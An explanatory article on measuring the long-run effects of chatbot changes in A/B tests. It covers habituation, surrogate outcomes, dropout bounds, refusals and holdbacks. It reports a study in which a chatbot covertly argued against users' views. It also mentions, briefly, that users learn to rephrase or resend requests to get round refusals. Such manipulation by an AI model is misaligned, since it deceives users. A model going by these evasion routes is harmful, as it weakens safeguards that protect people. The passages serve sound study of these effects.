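People may respond differently to a chatbot's hundredth reply than to its first, even if creators and the model stay the same throughout a test. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines novelty as a desire, which tends to fade, to use new technology, and uses "primacy" for the opposite pattern, in which engagement grows. When testing a change in an AI's behaviour, it helps to specify more precisely what is fading or growing.

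| Change in users | What happens | Likely error in a short test |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | People try the new version because it is new, then lose interest | Overstates use and enjoyment |
| Habituation | A joke, a compliment or a warning has less effect each time | Overstates the reaction, whether good or bad |
| Skill | People learn what to ask for and how to ask | Understates the benefit, or overstates a safeguard's effect if people learn to get round it |
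| Dependence | People want the AI more and find it harder to do without | Understates the harm, and may count heavier use as a success |

Novelty and habituation look alike on a graph because both make an early reaction fade. New customers can help tell them apart. They never used the old version, so the change isn't a novelty to them, but they can still tire of a chatbot's jokes. Opposite changes can also cancel out. If people enjoy a warmer chatbot less each week but depend on it more, their total use might not change.

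### How often a short test gives the wrong answer

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. Most thought that effects rarely change direction over time but often change in size. At Pinterest, for example, a notification badge raised the number of daily users by 7% at first and by 2.5% later.

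The exceptions include changes to content quality, which resemble safety changes. Facebook switched off some quality rules, such as its demotion of clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube demoted "trashy" videos and lost 0.5% of watch time in three weeks, but after three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group. A two-week test would have counted against the quality rule in both cases.

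Daily use also responds slowly. Participants from social media companies said that a ranking change takes about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, its average over a two-week test is only about 15% of that size. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbots may have a similar problem, but they warn that systematic public evidence is scarce, largely because long experiments are expensive. Teams also tend to end tests early when the effects are very large, so the existing long experiments may not be typical.

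### Giving everyone the same version

A company could run a long test and watch whether the gap between the groups grows, but the gap also moves with the seasons and with other product updates. At Google, these movements could be larger than the changes in users' habits, and the search ads team found it "basically impossible" to remove them with a statistical model.

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how their team measured changes in users by adding a post-period, in which both groups get the same version after months of an ordinary A/B test. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what they experienced earlier. If people who saw more ads for three months now click less than the control group on identical pages, they have learned to ignore ads because of the extra exposure.

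A post-period measures the change only after the test ends. To track it during the test, the team added a second group that gets the new version for one day only. Software picks a new group each day from a large pool of people who otherwise have the old version. On any given day, the long-exposed group and the one-day group both have the new version, so a difference between them shows the effect of longer exposure. In ten tests of ad changes, people's willingness to click moved towards a new stable level along roughly exponential curves.

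*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked determined whether they learned to ignore ads or to notice them. The results led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

It matters which version everyone gets at the end. Let $Y(h, v)$ be the average outcome for people with history $h$ who are using version $v$ today. The long-run effect of a launch then has two parts:

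$$Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{Y(\text{old},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{immediate effect}} + \underbrace{Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{new})}_{\text{effect of exposure}}.$$

Suppose a company makes its chatbot less flattering and asks people to rate its replies out of 100.

| Average rating | Old version today | New version today |
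|---|---|---|
| Three months on the old version | 70 | 64 |
| Three months on the new version | 66 | 69 |

The immediate effect is −6, but exposure adds 5 as people get used to blunter replies, so the long-run effect is only −1. If the company returned everyone to the old version, it would find a difference of −4, because people who are used to blunt replies now find the flattery irritating. The −4 is useful if the company may have to reverse the launch, but to predict the effect of keeping the new version, it needs the exposure effect of 5.

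One-day exposures suit search ads better than chatbots, because chatbot users would notice a sudden change of manner. Staggered starts would be less disruptive, since nobody would have to switch back. The company could give the new version to one random group twelve weeks before the comparison, to another four weeks before, and to a third on the day of the comparison. All three groups would then be using the same version in the same week.

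### Predicting long-run results from early ones

Companies rarely want to wait a year for an answer, so they look for a surrogate, an early outcome that can stand in for a later one. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early outcomes into a single prediction. An analyst takes older data that contain both the early outcomes $S$ and the long-run outcome $Y$, along with background characteristics $X$, and estimates

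$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S = s, X = x].$$

The analyst then calculates this prediction for everyone in the new test and subtracts the control group's average from the treatment group's. Suppose that in past data, each extra day of use in the first fortnight was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of still using the assistant a year later. If a new version adds half a day of early use on average, the predicted effect is a 2-point rise in the share of users who stay.

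The prediction depends on the surrogacy assumption, which is that once we know someone's early outcomes $S$ and background $X$, knowing which version $W$ they had doesn't help predict their long-run outcome $Y$ ($W \perp Y \mid S, X$). A warmer chatbot would break this assumption if it created an attachment that early use didn't reveal. Two people with the same number of active days would then have different long-run outcomes depending on their version. The method also needs the link between early and long-run outcomes to be the same in the old data and the new test.

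Athey and colleagues checked the method on a Californian job-training experiment with nine years of results. They hid the long-run outcomes at one site, Riverside, and used three other sites to estimate how short-run outcomes predict long-run ones. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to recover the programme's long-run effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those from using the actual long-run outcomes.

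The best-known check of the surrogate index on a digital product comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the first 14 days of 200 tests of personalization algorithms to predict the average over 63 days. The predictions led to the same statistical conclusion as the full 63 days about 95% of the time. Always answering "no clear effect" would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results was not significant. The method missed about a third of the changes that the full 63 days would have approved. It never approved a change that turned out to be significantly harmful, but two months is a short time for users to form habits.

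Past data can mislead because people with more free time use a product more both this week and next year, so use this week predicts use next year without causing it. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change can even raise early engagement while lowering long-term retention, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

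A surrogate's good record on earlier changes doesn't guarantee that it will work for a new one either. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) simulated a surrogate that satisfied the assumption for two past treatments but missed part of a new treatment's effect, because that treatment also affected the outcome in a way the surrogate didn't capture. They study language models that stand in for human participants, and point out that using them to predict long-run outcomes requires two surrogates: the simulated reaction has to predict the human reaction, and the human reaction has to predict the person's later behaviour.

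### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most informative published trial of how people change with exposure to a chatbot's manner. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B by adding a steering vector at strengths of −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. A steering vector is a fixed pattern of numbers that shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction. At +1, the model joked, claimed feelings and experiences of its own, and expressed interest in the user's life. At −1, it was cold and formal.

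The main study randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one version of the model, which they were asked to talk to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It also randomised whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking ("warm") models (+0.5 and +1) 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ("cold") ones (−0.5 and −1). By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Habituation explains only part of this change, because slightly more than half of it came from people growing to like the cold models. Ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session, while ratings of the warm models fell by 0.17. Helpfulness ratings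 did not differ between warm and cold models, and this did not change over the month.

Attachment, by contrast, rose over time with every version. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm models, and the gap grew by about 0.9 points a week.

Most of the rise came in the final week, so it may partly reflect that participants were about to lose access to the model when the study ended. Over the same month, participants felt less understood by the AI, and this decline was faster with the warm models.

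| Warm models compared with cold ones | After one session | After four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Engagingness | +11 points | +4 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +1.3 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +0.9 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Emotional and social health | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Both engagingness figures come from the main study, and the other one-session figures come from the follow-up survey. A company that tested for one session would have seen a more engaging chatbot with no detectable harm, and would probably have launched it. Early appeal was a poor surrogate for the results after four weeks, when the company would have seen a much smaller gain in appeal, no gain in health and a greater desire for AI companionship.

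Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who liked the AI less over time but were sadder to stop using it. They estimate that roughly 25% of people who used a warm model showed this pattern, compared with 21% of those who used a cold one, or one more person for every 23. The estimate is shaky because even a tiny fall in liking and a tiny rise in sadness were enough to count.

The one-session and four-week results come from separate studies, and participants were not randomly assigned between them. The one-session study was also smaller, so it could more easily miss an effect. Randomly assigning people to one session or twenty would have made the comparison more reliable. Attachment also varied with the size of the change. It peaked at a strength of +0.5 and was lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues place the typical model released in 2025 at about +0.28, so a modest increase in warmth from there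 could raise attachment.

Some effects take only days to appear. Participants settled within the first week on whether they saw the AI as a friend or a tool. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a five-day trial in which 992 people asked models for advice every day. In that time, personalized models changed their users' attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information.

### Separating the model from the prompts

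Skill can develop faster still. In December 2023, Jahani, Manning and colleagues asked people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for an image generator (*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, 2025). They analysed 1,893 participants, who each had at least ten tries with DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 invisibly rewriting their prompts. These models are long out of date, but the method is still useful.

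People with DALL-E 3 made closer copies, and they wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To find out how much the prompts contributed, the researchers replayed them. They ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 on both models, and did the same with those written for DALL-E 3. If $Q(m, p)$ is the average similarity to the target when model $m$ receives prompts $p$, then

$$Q(\text{new},p_{\text{new}}) - Q(\text{old},p_{\text{old}}) = \underbrace{Q(\text{new},p_{\text{old}}) - Q(\text{old},p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better model}} + \underbrace{Q(\text{new},p_{\text{new}}) - Q(\text{new},p_{\text{old}})}_{\text{better prompts}}.$$

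The total gain was 0.0164 on a similarity scale, with 51% due to the better model and 49% to the better prompts. This split is uncertain, because the p-value of 0.024 for the prompts' contribution implies a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.015. The prompts could therefore account for anywhere from a small fraction of the gain to most of it.

The new prompts did not detectably improve results when run on the old model, DALL-E 2. A post-period that returned everyone to that model would therefore have shown little of the skill they had gained. GPT-4's hidden rewriting of prompts removed 58% of the new model's advantage, often because it added details that people hadn't asked for.

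The same calculation can show how well a safety change will keep working over time. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests more often, and counts harmful answers per 1,000 such requests.

| Harmful answers per 1,000 dangerous requests | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from users of the old model | 40 | 10 |
| Prompts from users with three months on the new model | 42 | 25 |

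Replaying old prompts on the new model suggests a cut of 30. But some users have learned to rephrase their requests, which adds 15 back, so the real cut is 15. A company that tests a safeguard only on saved prompts would measure a cut of 30. Adaptation can also help. For example, nurses may learn to explain why they are asking about an overdose, so that the chatbot wrongly refuses them less often.

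Replay works best for single requests. In a longer conversation, each message responds to the model's previous reply, so a saved message may make no sense after a different reply. The company can replay opening messages, or have the new model answer only the last message of a saved conversation. It should also count how many dangerous requests people make, since the rate per request won't show whether they have given up or are trying more often.

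### When exposure doesn't build up

Longer exposure does not always produce a larger effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot platform and had people use it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 participants to groups for eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

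| Change in opinion towards the side argued | Standard deviations | Support for a $1,500 monthly payment |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point estimate has a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true value may be zero. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect either.

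One reason is that people received very little persuasion. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the treatment group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject, even though Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But low exposure doesn't explain everything. The researchers also replayed each person's earlier conversations under the persuasive instructions to predict how often the subject would arise. The third of participants with the highest predictions later had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the lowest third, but their opinions moved no further.

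The messages may have been too weak. The sentences about basic income totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, the model's warmth could affect every reply. The basic income experiment therefore doesn't show what eight weeks of open persuasion would do. In a separate test on the same platform, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. This moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later, so the effect of a stronger message can last.

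Covert persuasion made people rate the chatbot as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it, although the number of messages they sent during the eight weeks did not detectably fall. The researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week, whereas customers who felt the same way could have stopped using the chatbot.

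## Checking whether the change alters who is measured

When people stop using a chatbot during a test, the company can no longer observe what happens to them. Random assignment makes the two groups alike only at the start. If the new version drives away more people than the old one, or different people, the analyst will be comparing two different populations. The results can also be misleading if next year's users differ from those in the test, or if people take harmful requests to another product.

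### When one version loses more users

Suppose a company makes its chatbot stricter about dangerous topics. After three months, the control group has kept 95% of its users, and 4% of those had a harmful conversation in the final month. The treatment group has kept 90%, and the harm rate among them is 2%. The stricter version seems to have halved the harm rate, but the users most at risk may have left because it kept refusing them.

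The basic check is to count the users who are still present. The method in *Flexible Online Repeated Measures Experiment* (2015) keeps every user in their original group and records whether each one appeared in each period. Infrequent users are more likely to be absent, so a user's absence gives some information about how often they use the system.

When the groups lose different shares of their users, trimming bounds show how much the departures could matter. Lee (2008), in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection*, developed them to study the wages of people offered job training, since wages exist only for people who have jobs. In the chatbot example, suppose that the stricter version only drives people away, so anyone who would stay with it would also stay with the old one. The control group's remaining 95% then consists of 90% who would stay with either version and 5% who would have left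 the stricter one. That second group makes up

$$p = \frac{0.95 - 0.90}{0.95} = 5.26\%$$

of the remaining control users. The analyst can't tell which users they are, but can work out the two extremes by removing 5.26% of the remaining control users, first from those without a harmful conversation and then from those with one.

| Control users removed | Harm rate among the other control users | Effect on people who would stay either way |
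|---|---|---|
| Only unharmed users | 4.22% | −2.2 points |
| Every harmed user, plus some unharmed ones | 0% | +2.0 points |

The true effect could be anything from a 2.2-point fall to a 2-point rise, so its sign is unknown. Random noise would widen this range.

The 2-point rise is an extreme case, because it requires all the harm in the control group to fall on people whom the stricter version would have driven away. For the effect to be zero, 40% of those people would have to have harmful conversations under the old version, ten times the average rate. The company can judge whether that is plausible by checking how often the people who left each group had harmful conversations before the test. If the treatment group had kept at least 93.1% of its users, with the same harm rates, harm would have fallen even in the extreme case.

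The width of the bounds depends on the difference in departure rates between the two groups, not on how many people leave overall. In Lee's job-training data, wages were missing for about 54% of people 90 weeks after assignment. But the two groups had almost the same employment rate, so the bounds on the wage effect ran only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

All of this assumes that the change only drives people away, which the data on outcomes and departures can't confirm. A less flattering chatbot might lose some users and keep others who would have tired of the praise. In the example, 8% might leave because of the change while 3% stay because of it, which gives the same net loss of 5%. Lee describes a method by Zhang and Rubin that doesn't need the assumption if the two groups' retention rates add up to more than 100%. The method trims both groups, and in the example it gives a range from a 4.5-point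 fall to a 2.1-point rise.

Even if both versions lose 5% of their users, they may lose different kinds of users, so the analyst should also compare the remaining users on characteristics recorded before the test, such as age and past use.

Unequal dropout made the results of one AI experiment hard to interpret. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a field experiment on ways of working with AI in which a larger share of the control group than of the treatment group supplied usable results. On one task, the estimated effect was +0.77, but trimming 29.3% of the control group gave bounds of −1.58 to +1.90. On another task, the bounds were −7.01 to −3.34, so the effect was negative even at the upper bound.

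Weighting is an alternative when the analyst knows why people leave. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Two months later, after a second attempt, people who had talked to that chatbot were less likely to hold conspiratorial beliefs about the new event. The result held when the researchers gave extra weight to returning participants who had seemed unlikely to return. But unlike trimming bounds, weighting can correct only for reasons recorded in the data.

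### Whether refusals make people stop

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses this variation to estimate how refusals affect users, without running an experiment. One request, for a story in which a character from the film *Encanto* hypnotizes her cousin, appeared word for word in 10 conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model refused nine times and complied once.

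The data come from two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and cover 15 models, many of them long out of date. The analysis uses opening messages that an automated moderation tool gave at least a slight risk score. It adjusts for the message's text and score, then compares how often people send another message when the model's first response is a refusal and when it is an answer.

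The adjustment matters because people who send risky messages are often less likely to continue, whatever the model does. For Koala-13b, an early open model, people were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the adjustment reduced that gap to about 3 points.

Thirteen combinations of model and dataset had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, refusals reduced the share of people who sent another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. For one of those six, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the estimate was an increase of 8.2 points, with a 95% interval from −5.9 to 22.2. Kireyev attributed this increase to persistent users. Of their follow-up messages, 41% were blank, which prompted the model to respond again and often produced the content it had just refused. Of the follow-ups that contained text, 78% repeated the refused request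 or tried to get round the refusal.

The method assumes that nothing apart from the message's text and risk score affects both the refusal and the person's next move. A sign of a jailbreak attempt that the model detects but the adjustment leaves out would break this assumption. Kireyev calculates that in six of the 13 combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the result. The other seven results are less robust.

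The method also requires that similar messages have some chance of being refused and some chance of being answered. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky messages, often so predictably that there was too little chance variation for a precise estimate. The method assumes that one conversation doesn't affect another, although many people submitted the same message repeatedly. It also treats all refusals alike, but for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals reduced further messages by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6.

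The outcome is whether the user sends another message, not whether they close their account. Refused and answered conversations develop differently after the first response, so later messages no longer respond to similar situations. It is also hard to follow people over time in the logs, because LMSYS-Chat-1M has no user identifiers and WildChat has only scrambled IP addresses. Someone who opens a new chat and asks again counts as having stopped, even though they are still using the product. The 3 to 17 points therefore can't substitute for the 5-point gap in departures in the example.

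The trimming bounds assume that a stricter policy pushes everyone in the same direction. The persistent users give reason to doubt this, because refusals may make some people leave and others try harder.

An ordinary A/B test would measure account loss directly, but Kireyev explains why refusal policies are hard to test this way. The two versions differ on risky requests, so the company has to answer some that the policy would refuse, which raises an ethical problem. Businesses that reach a model through another company's interface usually can't adjust its refusals at all, and switching to another provider's model would also change ability, style, speed and cost. No one can run a new test on a retired model, whereas the log method works on old conversations. The ethical problem seems smaller when a company tests a stricter rule, because the control group keeps the existing one, but it grows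 if early results suggest that the existing rule is causing serious harm.

### Harm that moves to another product

Suppose each group in the departure example started with 100,000 users. In the final month, 3,800 control users and 1,800 treated users had a harmful conversation in the product. The harm rate among everyone originally assigned is therefore 3.8% in the control group and 1.8% in the treated group. These rates correctly describe harm inside the product, but everyone who left counts as unharmed.

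The stricter version lost 5,000 more users than the old one. If 2,000 of them have harmful conversations with another chatbot, there is no overall gain. If the other chatbot has weaker safeguards than the old version, the total number of harmful conversations could rise.

Harm can also move elsewhere even if no users leave. A user may keep using the stricter chatbot for work but ask about weapons elsewhere. The company's logs would then show an active account and fewer dangerous requests, just as they would if the user had stopped asking about weapons altogether.

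To check for this, the company has to collect data outside its own product. It could survey random samples of everyone assigned to each group, including people who have left, about which other assistants they use and what has happened to them. For harms such as self-injury or falling for a scam, the outcome matters more than which chatbot was involved. The company could also recruit volunteers before the test who agree to share their use of several assistants. Neither method would work well for deliberate misuse, because someone planning a fraud is unlikely to volunteer or answer honestly. Reports from victims or other companies would be more useful for that, though matching them to the test groups may be impossible.

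A search found no published measurement of how much harmful use moves between AI products. The closest work, *User preferences for large language model refusals*, uses votes from LMArena, a site where people choose the better of two models' responses. It estimates how the chance of refusal affects which model people prefer and whether they make risky requests, and models how moderation policies affect market shares. Proprietary models refused more than open-source ones but still had larger shares. The votes can show that refusals put people off a model, but not whether those people switch to another product.

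### When future users differ from those tested

A short test also over-represents frequent visitors, even if nobody leaves. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, imagine a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes all 100 daily visitors and about 50 of the others, so daily visitors make up two thirds of the sample but only half of the users. Someone who visits with probability $q$ each day has a $1-(1-q)^k$ chance of appearing in a test of $k$ days. A person who visits about once a month has only a 38% chance of appearing in a two-week test.

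A WeChat test shows how a shift in who is measured can change a decision. *Enhancing External Validity of Experiments with Ongoing Sampling* (Wang, Huang and Han, 2025) describes a nine-day trial, with 333,870 participants, of a search ranking that favoured content people had used the week before. After four days, the new ranking seemed to increase clicks, but from the fifth day on there was no significant effect. The researchers think frequent users joined first and benefited more because they had more recent activity for the ranking to use. They doubt that people were tiring of the new ranking, since it was hard to notice. To test whether the mix of users explains the result, one could follow only the people who joined on the first day. If it does, their response should stay steady.

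They correct for this by estimating each kind of user's chance of having joined the test so far and giving more weight to underrepresented kinds. The system also warns experimenters not to stop the test while some kinds of user are still too rare for this weighting to work. Across 600 WeChat experiments, the method raised the rate of correctly identified effects by about 28–37% and cut the false positive rate by about 17–29%.

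Companies can use the same idea to predict the effect on future users. Suppose a safety change reduces the rate of harmful conversations by 1 percentage point among experienced users and by 5 points among newcomers. In the test, 80% of users are experienced, but the company expects 60% of next year's users to be newcomers.

| | Experienced | Newcomers | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in harm | 1 point | 5 points | – |
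| Share of test users | 80% | 20% | 1.8 points |
| Expected share next year | 40% | 60% | 3.4 points |
| Weight per test user | 0.5 | 3 | – |

Each weight is the group's future share divided by its share in the test. Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because it now relies heavily on a small group. Here it is only as precise as one from half as many users.

*Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) gives the example that if less experienced programmers gain more from using AI in code reviews, a trial on students will overstate the benefit to professionals.

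Reweighting works only if the recorded characteristics capture the differences that matter. It also can't account for people missing from the test. If a company tests a change only on adults but expects children to use the system next year, it has no children's results to give more weight to.

The change can also alter who the future users are. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (Ma, 2024) models a recommender with two groups of users, where new users keep joining and existing users keep leaving. A new algorithm raises recommendation quality from 25% to 43.8% for the poorly served group and lowers it from 75% to 70.3% for the well-served group.

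In a one-period test, the new algorithm looks better on both measures. Average quality rises from 62.5% to 63.7%, and the share of users who leave falls from 14.1% to 13.6%. But in the long run the platform has fewer users, and average quality falls to 61.1%. The table shows why, assuming 500 new users of each kind arrive every period.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Well-served users who leave each period | 9.4% | 11.1% |
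| Well-served users in the long run | 5,333 | 4,491 |
| Poorly served users who leave each period | 28.1% | 21.1% |
| Poorly served users in the long run | 1,778 | 2,370 |
| All users in the long run | 7,111 | 6,861 |

The well-served group leaves slowly, so its losses take a long time to build up. In Ma's simulation, the total number of users stayed above its old level until the seventh period. To find the long-run number of each kind of user, the company can divide that group's arrivals per period by the share who leave during the test. The calculation is exact in this model, but a real company would have to assume that arrivals and departure rates stay the same.

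### Turnover that looks like adaptation

When users come and go, an average can change even if no individual does. Suppose half of a chatbot's users rate its new, blunter replies 80 out of 100 and the other half rate them 50, so the average is 65. If half of the second group leaves, the average rises to 70 even though nobody has changed their rating. The rise could be mistaken for users getting used to bluntness.

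The remedy is to compare each person's early and late ratings, and to separately report the ratings from people who left. If each person who stayed gave the same rating both times, whether 80 or 50, the rise in the average rating came from people leaving.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found this kind of pattern in conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They compared random samples of all conversations with the histories of about 12,000 individual users. Across all conversations, the number of messages per conversation rose by about half. But among people who used Copilot on 11 to 25 days, this number fell between the first and last quarters of their histories. Simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of all tasks, while individual users' mix of tasks changed little.

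Much of the difference came from people who joined later and used Copilot differently from the start. Frequent users also behaved differently from occasional users in their earliest conversations, so most of the difference between those two groups was not learned through use.

These results concern coarse features such as message length and type of task. They don't contradict the growing attachment in Kirk and colleagues' trial, which would not have been visible in Copilot's logs. Hicke and Tomlinson also point out that individuals may have changed in opposite directions, with their changes cancelling out in the averages.

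They repeated the analysis on WildChat and warn that its users are very unusual. WildChat offered free access to GPT models through Hugging Face, a site popular with AI developers, and its users most resembled Copilot's most active users. Many of its prompts also followed identical templates, which suggests automated use. These differences matter for the refusal estimates because nine of the 13 came from WildChat. Kireyev likewise warns against applying the size of those estimates to consumer products and recommends that companies run the method on their own logs.

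### Simulated users change too

Simulated users can also change with the version being tested. A company can ask a language model to play the same person with both versions, and no one will leave, but Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Intervention* that the model may not keep playing the same person. In their example, a model plays a 30-year-old man talking to a health coach. The model may start playing a serious athlete if the coach uses technical language, or someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. Any difference the company measures between the versions could then come partly from the difference between the two simulated men.

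To detect this, the researchers asked simulated users about traits that the change couldn't affect. In one experiment, an assistant either praised or criticized a book, and the simulated user then stated their race, citizenship and political views. A real person's race doesn't depend on how an assistant describes a book, but for several models the answers differed between the two conditions. The researchers measured the gap with the total variation distance,

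$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac12 \sum_z \big|P(z \mid \text{new version}) - P(z \mid \text{old version})\big|,$$

where $z$ runs over the possible answers. If 50% of simulated users call themselves Democrats with one version and 40% with the other, and the rest call themselves Republicans, the distance is 0.1.

Describing the simulated person in more detail often reduced the gap, especially when the details were relevant to the topic. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes widened it, and for one model, GPT-OSS-20B, extra detail made little difference in conversations with an assistant. Even when nothing has changed, the distance is slightly above zero by chance. Measuring the distance between two runs of the same version would show how large that chance difference is.

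## Deciding whether to launch, and watching afterwards

A team that waits for the results before deciding what counts as success can usually find some measure that improved. Before the test starts, the company should therefore write down which launch effect it wants, how much of each harm it will accept, how it will raise the treatment share, and what would make it switch the change off.

For the new ranking in the worked example, the desired effect could be a fall in harmful exposures per user six months after everyone has it. The harm limits would cover things the ranking could make worse, such as how often it demotes harmless posts. Suppose the limit is a rise of 1 percentage point, and a small test estimates a rise of 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to 1.9. The estimated rise isn't statistically significant, but the true rise could be nearly twice the limit. It is better to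 launch only if the whole interval lies below the limit, because a rule of "no significant harm" is easiest to pass with a test too small to detect any.

### Raising the share in stages

In a staged rollout, the company gives the change to, say, 1% of users, then 5%, 25% and 50%, and checks the results before each step, so a bad version reaches few people before someone stops it. But small stages easily miss rare harms. If none of $n$ users suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For a product with a million users, a 1% stage with no cases rules out only rates above about 3 in 10,000.

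Some serious harms are about that rare. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, New York Times, 2025). If a new version raised that rate by half, a test would need about 112,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

Small stages also give creators little reason to adapt, so Zheng and Zhao recommend including a stage with an even split.

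The company also has to decide what triggers a rollback to the old version. Rolling back only if treated users do worse than control users would miss harm to other people. Suppose the new ranking drives so many harassers towards new targets that $Y = 10 - 3Z + 4s$. Launching it would then raise harmful exposures from 10 to 11 per user.

| Treatment share | Treated users | Control users | Reduction | All users |
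|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.04 | 10.04 | 3 | 10.01 |
| 25% | 8 | 11 | 3 | 10.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 12 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 100% | 11 | – | – | 11 |

A trigger based on the difference between the groups would never fire. The company should also watch the control group's level and the average for all users. It should preferably compare both with regions that don't have the change yet, since bad news could also raise these figures.

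Frequent checks cause false alarms. A company that checks a harmless change ten times as the data build up, at the usual 5% level, has about a 19% chance of at least one "significant" result. That risk is tolerable for a rollback, where a false alarm means a few days' delay, but the decision to launch should rest on a date and a threshold fixed in advance.

Rolling back a change may not undo the habits people formed while it was live. In the sleep-reminder experiment, late-night use was still higher eight weeks after the boost ended.

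### What a 5% holdback misses

A holdback is a small group that stays on the old version after launch. Both groups live through the same news and seasons, so the company can see whether the ranking's benefit to its own users grows or fades over many months. But a holdback doesn't measure the full effect of the launch. With 5% of users held back, the treatment share $s$ is 0.95:

| Weekly harmful exposures per user | Benefit spreads (−2s) | Harm moves to others (+2s) |
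|---|---|---|
| Everyone before launch | 10 | 10 |
| Users with the new ranking | 5.1 | 8.9 |
| Held-back users | 8.1 | 11.9 |
| Reduction shown by the holdback | 3 | 3 |
| True effect of launch | 5 | 1 |

The held-back users still have the old ranking, but the new one affects them through other users. When the benefit spreads, their exposures fall from 10 to 8.1 because the other 95% pass on less abuse. The holdback therefore shows the same difference of 3 as the original test, and this agreement is not evidence for or against spillover.

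Holding people back also exposes them to more harm if the new version is safer. With a million users, a 5% holdback leaves 50,000 people with three extra harmful exposures each per week, or 150,000 in total. A 1% holdback would cut that total to 30,000 and still be large enough to measure a difference of 3 easily, with a standard error of about 0.1 if individual exposures have a standard deviation of 10.

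Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, keeps no long-term holdback. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) explain in *SAGE* that company policy forbids leaving users on a version the company strongly believes is worse.

Another option is to keep nearly everyone in a few randomly chosen regions on the old ranking. Like randomizing treatment shares before launch, this comes closer to measuring the full launch effect, but the estimate is imprecise because there are so few regions.

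### Comparing before and after

A before-and-after comparison can detect the spillover that a holdback misses. When the benefit spreads, the average across all users falls from 10 to 5.25, a drop of 4.75. Because 5% of users were held back, dividing that drop by 0.95 gives the true effect of 5.

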